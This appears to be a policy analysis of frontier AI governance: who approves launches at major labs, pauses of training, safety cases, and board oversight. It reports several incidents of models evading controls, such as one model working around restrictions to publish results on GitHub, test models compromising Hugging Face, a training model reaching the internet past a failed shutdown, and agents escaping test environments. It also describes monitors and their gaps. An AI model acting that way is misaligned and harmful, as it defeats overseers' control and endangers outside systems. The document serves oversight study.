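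If the people who judge a model's dangers report, a level or two up, to the executive responsible for producing better models, a borderline result may reach SAG in a milder form than the testers would have chosen. Nothing public shows that this has happened. But SAG has no veto, so its influence depends heavily on the strength of the reports it receives, and changing who writes them could matter as much as changing SAG's formal powers. In May 2026, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework still listed a Head of Preparedness among the officials who could propose changes to the framework, but the August statement referred only to the head of safety.

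### Anthropic's two approvers

Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of SAG. The company gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy.

Under Anthropic's current policy, the company's own specialists assess the risks and draft the main document, the Risk Report. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the officer, who decide whether the assessment is good enough and what it means for any plans to develop or release a model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision, the report and the internal comments afterwards.

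However, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each launch. The hypothetical model would probably be ready between two reports. If Anthropic judged it significantly more capable than every model whose risks it had already analysed in public, it would have to publish an analysis of the new model too. If not, the earlier analysis would stand, along with whatever the company put in the new model's system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. The procedure of drafting, criticism and joint approval applies to Risk Reports. Between reports, the main safeguard is the officer's general duty to approve "relevant" decisions about development and deployment, so somebody must first judge how much more capable the new model is.

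The borderline result would cause less trouble at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because Anthropic already promises ASL-3 protections against help with known biological weapons. These include classifiers, restricted exemptions for trusted users and rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters. If the model might have crossed the threshold, the practical answer is to apply those measures and check that they work on it. The policy does not specify which tests determine whether a model has crossed the threshold, because Anthropic thinks it is too early to say in detail.

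The policy seems to let the officer block a launch, because it calls for approval by both the officer and the chief executive. But it has no rule for a disagreement between them, and the officer works for the company that the chief executive runs. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder is harder to push aside than an ordinary manager, but Kaplan also has a large personal stake in the company's success and has helped build the models he is supposed to judge.

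The post combines several roles that many organisations would separate. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it where it is unclear, approves decisions under it and receives complaints about violations. For the hypothetical model, the same person could decide that it was not a significant step up, conclude that no new analysis was necessary, and approve the launch. Anthropic has partly limited the danger by letting staff report violations anonymously and choose a recipient other than the officer, and by requiring that at least one board member receive any complaint about the officer's own conduct.

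Anthropic also lets far more of its employees see the evidence than OpenAI does. At least 200 of them receive the complete Risk Report, and everyone with regular clearance gets a version with minimal cuts. OpenAI employees have to ask for a summary. Access to the report doesn't give Anthropic's employees a vote, but a weak argument is harder to sustain when several hundred well-informed colleagues can read it. The August 2026 *Risk Report* also includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the danger from misaligned models.

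The competitor's launch could change who decides. If Anthropic justified its own launch mainly by pointing out that similar help was already available elsewhere, the board and the Trust would also have to approve it. This is a good rule, since that argument is tempting and rarely easy to disprove. But the chief executive and the officer are the first to judge how much the argument matters, so they could avoid the extra approval by presenting it as a minor consideration.

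### Google DeepMind's councils

Google's committees appear to do more than advise. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind named three: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Safety Compliance Council. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

The hypothetical model's score would count as an alert, meaning that the model might be approaching a critical capability level. Staff would assess how close it was and draw up a response plan, which one or more of the councils would have to approve. If they concluded that the model had reached the level, Google could not make it generally available until an appropriate governance body had judged the safety case adequate. Google faced a fairly similar situation in August 2025, when it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep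 Think had reached the alert level for help with weapons of this kind. It released the model to paying subscribers with extra precautions.

On paper, a council can stop a launch by refusing its approval. Critics point out that no body is clearly able to do so against the wishes of executives, and the framework's wording supports this criticism. The framework presents the three councils as examples of suitable bodies but does not specify which of them must approve a given model, what happens if two councils disagree, or whether a more senior executive can overrule them. A product manager who expected one council to object could reasonably ask whether another could approve the model instead.

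In April 2025, Google DeepMind described its Responsibility and Safety Council as co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice-president for responsibility. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council. They have real authority, and a refusal from them would probably hold. But they are also executives, so the councils let part of the management restrain the rest. The councils would be much less useful if the whole leadership wanted to launch.

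### Meta and Microsoft

Meta says less about who decides. Under its February 2025 framework, internal and outside experts assess a model and advise "senior-level decision-makers", who decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework does not give these managers' job titles, so an outsider could not tell who would be responsible for releasing the hypothetical model. xAI says even less, naming no deciding body.

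Meta also has a separate and much larger system for reviewing changes to its apps, such as new features and new uses of personal data. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90 percent of these risk assessments. Product teams had generally needed approval from human reviewers. Under the new process, they would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision, along with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. But NPR reported that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

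Meta went ahead with the plan. In October 2025, Business Insider reported that the company was cutting jobs in its risk organisation because automated checks had replaced much of the manual work. Some of this automation is easy to defend, since a person who approves thousands of trivial changes will eventually stop reading them carefully. But a questionnaire relies on the product team to recognise the risks in its own product, and a team that missed one would answer honestly and get approval. Frontier models go through the other process, so this does not mean that software would approve the hypothetical model, though it could approve many of the features through which people would later use it.

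Microsoft identifies its decision-makers a little more precisely. Its Office of Responsible AI, set up in 2019, writes the company's internal rules and advises on uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. For the most capable models, Microsoft's framework requires staff to send the test results and a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates. Staff must argue that safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that the company can deploy the model securely. The officers make the final decision, as an executive does at OpenAI, but Microsoft specifies what the specialists must argue in their recommendation.

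In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI took the unusual step of creating a joint Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. Each company's members could in principle object if the other moved too fast, but both companies sometimes bypassed the board. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. In 2025, Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. When one director asked for proof, it turned out that the safety board had approved only one.

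It is unclear whether the joint board still does anything. Neither of OpenAI's current frameworks gives it a role in approving launches. Its history suggests that a board's formal power to approve launches has little effect unless someone reliably checks before each launch that the board has approved it.

| Company | Who writes the assessment | Who reviews it | Who decides | Can the reviewers block a launch? |
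|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | No |
| Anthropic | Internal specialists | Colleagues and usually trusted outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The officer apparently can; the others cannot |
| Google DeepMind | Internal staff | One or more of three councils | The council whose approval is required | On paper, but perhaps not against senior executives |
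| Meta | Internal and outside experts | Unnamed senior managers | The same managers | The managers can; the experts cannot |
| Microsoft | Internal staff | Specialists who make a recommendation | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | No |

### Advice or a veto

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urges OpenAI to remove its leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), but there are good reasons to leave the decision with one person.

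One argument for letting the chief executive decide is accountability, because everyone then knows whom to blame for a bad launch. If a committee can block him, he can blame the committee for approving the model, and its members can blame each other. Another argument is that safety reviewers know a great deal about pathogens or cyberattacks, but less about how a delay would affect customers or whether the new model has better protections than the one people are using today. A reviewer who will suffer for every disaster and gain nothing from a useful product may well become too cautious.

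Speed is the more practical reason. A committee with a veto can stop a launch by failing to decide, and the clause about filibusters exists to prevent that. In an emergency, the company might also need to release a fix faster than a committee can meet. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for urgent reports, but it would help little if the reviewers were divided.

A veto could make reviewers less candid. An adviser can write that a model worries her without taking responsibility for stopping it. If writing that would automatically delay the launch by a month, colleagues will press her to soften it first, and she may save her objections for the worst cases.

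The argument for a veto begins with the one-sided pressure to launch. The benefits of a launch are immediate and easy to count, whereas the harm is uncertain, may come much later and may fall on people outside the company. The chief executive has to answer to investors and customers who want the product, and when a competitor is a week ahead, it is very easy to interpret an ambiguous biology result as reassuring. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, although some of its testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. This was far less serious than a pathogen, but it shows how decision-makers can give good-looking figures more weight than experts' unease.

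Supporters of advisory review can point out that chief executives do hold models back. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and two months later Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As far as outsiders can tell, no committee had to force either decision. These cases show that a chief executive can be cautious when persuaded, but a veto is meant for when reviewers fail to persuade him. Outsiders cannot judge how often reviewers fail, because a company that launches over their objections has little reason to announce it.

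However, a veto would not help much if the leadership could choose who held it. A chief executive who could no longer override SAG would still appoint its members every year and would have a stronger reason to appoint agreeable ones. The veto would therefore have to come with longer terms and protection from dismissal. On its own, the Future of Life Institute's proposal would probably achieve less than its supporters hope.

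The rule for an unfinished review may matter more than either. At OpenAI, the chief executive can launch a model before SAG finishes its review. A company could instead require a written opinion from its reviewers before any launch, let the chief executive reject it, and publish any rejection. He would remain the one accountable person, and a deadline would stop the reviewers from delaying him indefinitely. But he would have to overrule them in public, which is less comfortable than doing so in a meeting. For the hypothetical model, the experts who thought a novice could make the pathogen would have put that in writing before the launch, though this would not settle whether they were right. People outside the company would also learn if the chief executive had gone ahead against SAG's advice.

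## How training and internal use are reviewed before launch

By the time of a launch review, the developer's staff have already trained the model, tested it with its refusals weakened and often used it in their own work. Refusing the launch cannot undo anything that went wrong during that time. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) made this case when developers' safety testing still centred on release. An AI agent inside a company might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or win over human supporters, and tests scheduled just before deployment would catch none of it. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens have to take strict precautions long before anyone sells a product, and METR thought developers of powerful AI should too. It also objected that companies building models in secret expose the public to risks it neither knows about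 nor has accepted.

OpenAI ran into a mild version of the problem in the first half of 2026. Some of its staff had access to a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had also disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. They told it to post some results only to the company's Slack. It spent an hour finding a way round its restrictions, whereas earlier models had given up, and then published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI withdrew the model and added a monitor that follows a whole session, since each step could look harmless on its own. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new monitor caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged what it missed to be minor, so it gave some staff access again. The company's standard tests had missed the behaviour, so a review just before launch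 would probably have missed it too.

### OpenAI from July to October 2026

OpenAI published its account of that model on 20 July. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on the same day the company discovered that models under test had compromised Hugging Face's systems. A launch review could not have prevented this, because OpenAI was not launching the models. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the evaluators had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full abilities. After later tests, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

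The company's monitoring had a similar gap. Before July it concentrated on staff use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It did not monitor every test or training run in which a model used tools.

OpenAI first responded by stopping frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. In late July it also began the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Staff reviewed the halted work case by case to decide what could resume, and gave priority to research on safety and on alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it has not quantified either.

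Meanwhile, on the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet a stricter security standard and required monitoring whenever the model acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presented the slowdown as required by the Preparedness Framework. It may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

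Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework itself (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It now also wanted evidence throughout training that a model was behaving as intended, and the existing thresholds provided little such evidence.

On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large reinforcement learning run that it had held back longest, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. On 1 September it formally placed Astra at the Critical level. The model had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but the company worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so its staff built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed that summer. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and came across two previously unknown flaws. Outside the automated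 tests, experts watched it find and exploit new weaknesses in a well-defended browser and operating system.

In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, both against malicious users and against harm the model might initiate. To test the safeguards against malicious users, OpenAI tried to talk the model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5 percent of these requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Since about one request in twelve still got past the model, OpenAI also relied on classifiers, set stricter limits for accounts it considered risky, and restricted the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. To test whether the model would initiate harm, OpenAI built a test based on the July incident. In this test, a model facing a very hard task could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving it.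 Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the perfect score should be treated with some caution because models can often recognise a test, and this one was modelled on a famous incident.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and described it in its *Safety overview* (2026) as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying users were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It was also the first OpenAI model whose training other models had significantly helped to supervise. OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions on Astra's most powerful cyber tools would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security weaknesses, according to Axios'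 *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The company released Astra 27 days after the finding that it might be Critical. It had started some of the work in July, so it had more time than these dates suggest. Still, the same organisation set the standard, did the work and decided that the work met the standard, while a finished product was ready for release.

The second pause came less than three weeks after the release. On 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to have no live internet access reached a public chatbot. Under the rules OpenAI had announced in August, its monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff should pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alert came within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for about two and a half hours after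 the alert, longer than the rules allowed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It disclosed the incident on 25 September and lifted the pause on 1 October. By then it had acknowledged dozens of other cases of its agents acting without permission on the internet, but Kahn points out that this was the first it had reported that occurred after 20 July. He takes it as a sign that the August measures were insufficient. That is hard to dispute for the controls that were supposed to keep the model offline and stop the run. This may not have been the only failure. Transluce, an independent research firm, said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not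 responded to questions about this when Kahn wrote.

### Safety cases for training runs

The September pause was an early public example of a safety case being used during training. Engineers in dangerous industries have long written such arguments before putting a system into service, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties safety cases for AI to deployment. OpenAI wants to use them much earlier, to decide whether a training run may continue.

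A safety case breaks the claim that an activity is safe into smaller claims and assumptions, each with its own evidence, so that a reviewer can see what the conclusion depends on. The argument for the September run depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet and on monitors detecting any attempt that succeeded. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the incident "exposed a gap in our controls over network restrictions". Because the first assumption no longer held, the argument no longer supported continuing, and OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming the repair and having its staff attack the system again. A company without a written argument could have stopped the run just as quickly, but it would have had more trouble specifying the conditions for restarting.

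OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI doubts that AI developers can soon make safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. The September argument failed for a more ordinary reason, a configuration error that a persistent colleague might have found beforehand. People who want a run to continue also tend to write persuasive arguments for it, whether or not those arguments are right.

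The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would rather not depend on such arguments for now. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. It expects decisions to block a model's training or release to remain contested, given the state of risk assessment. A cap is easier to check, but it slows the whole field by a set amount and doesn't show whether a particular training run is secure, so a company under a cap would still need something like a safety case.

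### The November rules and their cost

EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the rules OpenAI published on 18 November for safety reviews as a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. Before staff use a model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before release, the company runs further tests and examines the alerts from internal use.

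This last step sensibly uses evidence that a launch committee might otherwise never see. It also makes employees part of the test. If a model behaves badly only after days of real work, it will do so first on OpenAI's own systems. That is better than on a customer's, but OpenAI's systems include the ones it uses to build and secure its next models.

Under the rules, Control Room, a system OpenAI introduced on 9 November to track and stop AI work, should cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an order to halt a job. That limit does not include the time someone needs to notice a problem and give the order, though in September, detection took far less time than stopping the run. Two other rules address these delays. Work now pauses automatically if a frontier research model reaches the internet, and those models stop producing output if Control Room becomes unavailable.

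Monitoring is also expensive. In August OpenAI estimated that it takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than adjusting its parameters. If a model under test uses 1,000 hours of chip time, the monitors use about 200 more, though the share varies considerably with the kind of work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* overstates this as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster devoted to policing other models. The 20 percent applies only to monitored inference, which excludes pretraining, for instance, and pretraining takes enormous computing power. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers. A company that had less money, or believed its competitors did no monitoring, would be strongly tempted to monitor less,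 even at the correct figure.

The rules also let employees flag incidents for possible public disclosure, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. Disclosure had also become a legal issue. On the day OpenAI published the rules, EconoTimes reported that California was suing the company over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped test environments.

### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

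Anthropic delayed training its next model without an incident of this kind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the delay on 30 November in a sequel to a September essay that had called for slower AI development, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, so it put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Roger Dearnaley, commenting under that post, adds that Anthropic is also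 moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which may set it back more than the delay.

Using its own model of AI progress, the AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it suspects this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods while the training run waits, so the run should produce a better model than it would have in November.

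Amodei and the forecasters are measuring different things, so both can be right. A six-week delay may shrink Anthropic's commercial lead considerably while barely changing when the world gets dangerous AI. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, and the estimate doesn't show whether the delay was worth it for those purposes. If the company uses the six weeks well, the model will be safer when it arrives, even if the arrival date hardly changes. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether it did unless Anthropic publishes what it changed.

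Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The forecasters think this matters more, provided that Anthropic continues the practice while AI takes over AI research, because the delays accumulate with each new model.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
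|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, which Amodei proposes as law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland welcomes both measures but thinks they are far too weak. His group believes that keeping the risk very small would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risk very small, and he rejects a full stop as neither feasible nor desirable.

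A waiting period requires no judgement about how dangerous a model is, and anyone with access to the records can check whether 14 days have passed. It gives staff time to study a model before it starts shaping its successors, but it doesn't require them to find anything out, and a poorly understood model can still be put to work once the wait ends. OpenAI's stage reviews have the opposite problem, because they depend on evidence that reviewers have to interpret. The two would work better together, and Amodei's proposals for legislation combine them. He wants companies to assess risks whenever they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, in addition to observing the waiting period and having outside assessors inside the companies.

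The need to review both training and internal use is growing. In November, EconoTimes reported that OpenAI had placed GPT-6.2 Astra at its High level for AI self-improvement. Such an ability would speed up AI development most in a developer's own research, whether or not the company ever releases the model.

### What Google and the others disclose

Google DeepMind's rule for large-scale internal use covers only models with advanced abilities in AI research. A model with dangerous hacking skills would need a safety case before release but, as the framework is worded, not before thousands of employees used it. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists the councils that approve response plans. These councils can become involved earlier, because a test result triggers their review and could come during training.

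METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that developers' policies typically provide for evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. Microsoft's and Meta's rules also cover the period before launch because they include promises to halt development. Outsiders can learn very little from such promises about which unreleased models employees are using today, what those models can reach on the company's network, or who approved this. xAI's thresholds do not seem to bind even its releases, so it seems unlikely to have an effective check on models before staff use them. DeepSeek and Mistral had published no safety framework by the end of 2025 that could require such a check.

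This silence does not mean that nothing happens. According to eWeek, Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models gained access to real organisations during evaluations. OpenAI looks worst partly because it has published the most, and a company that monitored its own tests less closely would have fewer incidents to report.

### Existing rules and improvised ones

| Step in 2026 | What prompted it | Basis at the time |
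|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week training pause, from late July | The Hugging Face incident | Improvised |
| Limits on work with Astra, from 7 August | Test results | The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI applied before it was sure of the level |
| Release of Astra, 3 September | OpenAI's finding that the safeguards sufficed | The Preparedness Framework, with safeguards the company strengthened that summer |
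| OpenAI's second pause, 20 September to 1 October | Internet access during training | The August pause rule for the affected run; a new decision for all the other work |
| Reviews between stages, published 18 November | The incidents since July | New rules |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay, announced 30 November | No incident | Allowed by its policy, but not required |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Amodei's proposals for legislation | An experiment |

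The Astra slowdown is the best evidence for written thresholds. OpenAI had decided years earlier that a Critical model would need safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model. It slowed the work within a day of getting the test results, on suspicion alone. It did not have to come up with the principle under pressure, though it may have moved faster because the Hugging Face incident had happened less than three weeks earlier.

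The same framework was of little help in July. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, and it had no part in the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI must have rated the models involved High or below, where development can continue. The company had assumed, in effect, that a model below Critical could do severe damage only if the public used it or its own staff used it on a large scale. A routine evaluation showed that this was wrong. A better test of cyber skills would not have fixed this problem, because the models could cause trouble without reaching the Critical threshold.

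Aviation acquired many of its rules by improvising after accidents, but a company that improvises its response also decides for itself how long to stop and when it has done enough. OpenAI ended both of its pauses after its own finding that the problem was under control, and the first finding proved wrong within weeks. Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong, which is preferable, but its delay sets no standard for the next one. Amodei says only that the company hopes to formalise these steps over time.

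OpenAI has put more in writing, but it describes its stage reviews in a company publication and has not yet added them to a revised Preparedness Framework. The document it wrote for regulators covers models in external use, but covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model evading human oversight. California's legal duty to comply applies to that kind of published framework, so if OpenAI skipped the review before staff use next spring, it might break a public promise but not the law.

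## Boards, trusts and ethics councils above management

The executives who approve a launch or end a training pause answer to a board of directors. In an ordinary company, the directors mainly protect the interests of shareholders, who usually want the product on sale. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore given some authority over safety to people who are supposed to put the company's public mission before its profits. Several developers have also set up councils of ethicists, doctors or security specialists, which can only advise.

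Formal powers achieve little if the company can refuse to comply. OpenAI's directors learned this in November 2023, when they used a board's strongest power and fired the chief executive, Sam Altman.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the whole business, and its directors had no duty to make money for investors. The board had six members: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November, Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

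Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to accept, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Many of them were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and was unlikely to survive Altman's departure. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats.

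The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but they needed the staff and Microsoft to accept the decision, and they had told neither enough to persuade them. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the directors were poorly informed before they dismissed him.

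Altman's dismissal is an imperfect test of a safety board, because nobody was trying to stop a model. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for the new board, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. It found that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Former directors criticised his honesty again under oath in May 2026, while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But Musk had claimed that Altman and Brockman abandoned a charity to enrich insiders, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

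### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Altman was one of its first members, so he would have helped review his own decisions. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that he left in September, when the committee gained the power to delay launches.

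Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, the only outside director to keep his seat after the 2023 crisis, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony lawyer Nicole Seligman. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the four members on safety evaluations before major releases and report on monitoring afterwards.

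The committee's position became much stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the restructuring back to Altman's dismissal and return. OpenAI first wanted to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, could have sued to block the change, but they agreed not to object in return for a list of conditions.

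Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can demand stronger protections or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the information its directors regularly receive. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

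This power goes well beyond the Safety Advisory Group's power to advise. It also partly makes up for the thresholds' vague wording, because the committee does not have to prove that a model has crossed one. The committee is not limited to catastrophes either. Kolter told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fortune (2025), that its remit covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which would include a chatbot that damages people's mental health.

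Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since provided some evidence, testifying at the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up others. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said that nobody had pushed back. OpenAI has not explained which models these were or what worried the committee. Management may have complied readily because it respects the committee, or because the committee has never asked for anything very expensive.

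### What the committee knew in the summer of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face raised a harder question, because the important decisions did not concern a launch. Not For Private Gain has pieced together the events from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. In May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating through an improvised message board. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a particular evaluation but advised that it did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later, before the attack on Hugging Face.

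At several points in those two months, a committee with a right of approval could have insisted on a halt. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee while the evaluations were still running. OpenAI has also not published the contract that contains the approval right or explained which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions. A manager could reasonably have regarded repairing a crashed server as routine engineering.

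The Preparedness Framework adds to the uncertainty because OpenAI last updated it before the restructuring, so it does not include the committee's newer powers. The later Frontier Governance Framework gives the committee a role in overseeing material changes to that document, but describes no step at which the committee must approve a particular model. However, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra. These descriptions can both be accurate if the committee's authority comes from the unpublished contract. It is unclear whether the committee had any part in the later decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

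The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff to oversee the company. Under the agreement with California, the company must provide the personnel and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision if the two disagree, so the committee could probably get its own analysts if the board insisted.

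That board may not be eager to insist, because most of its members also sit on the company's board. For most of the first year, Kolter was the only member who didn't. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who were appointed to both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The attorneys general had anticipated part of this problem and required the nonprofit to add, within a year, a second director who would serve only on its board.

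In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who will attend meetings of the company's board without a vote and has joined the Safety and Security Committee. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and helped develop the method of training models on human judgements of their answers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's practices by joining. He is the committee's second member who can read the technical evidence himself and so relies less on management's summary of it.

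The committee also needs employees who will tell it what the summary leaves out. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, appealed to the committee and two other internal bodies in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside safety organisations as they had before. They denied leaking to the press and said they had acted within the company's norms. Outsiders cannot judge the dismissals from one side's letter. But if the researchers are right that their former colleagues are afraid, the committee will hear less from employees, whatever its contract entitles it to see.

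### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

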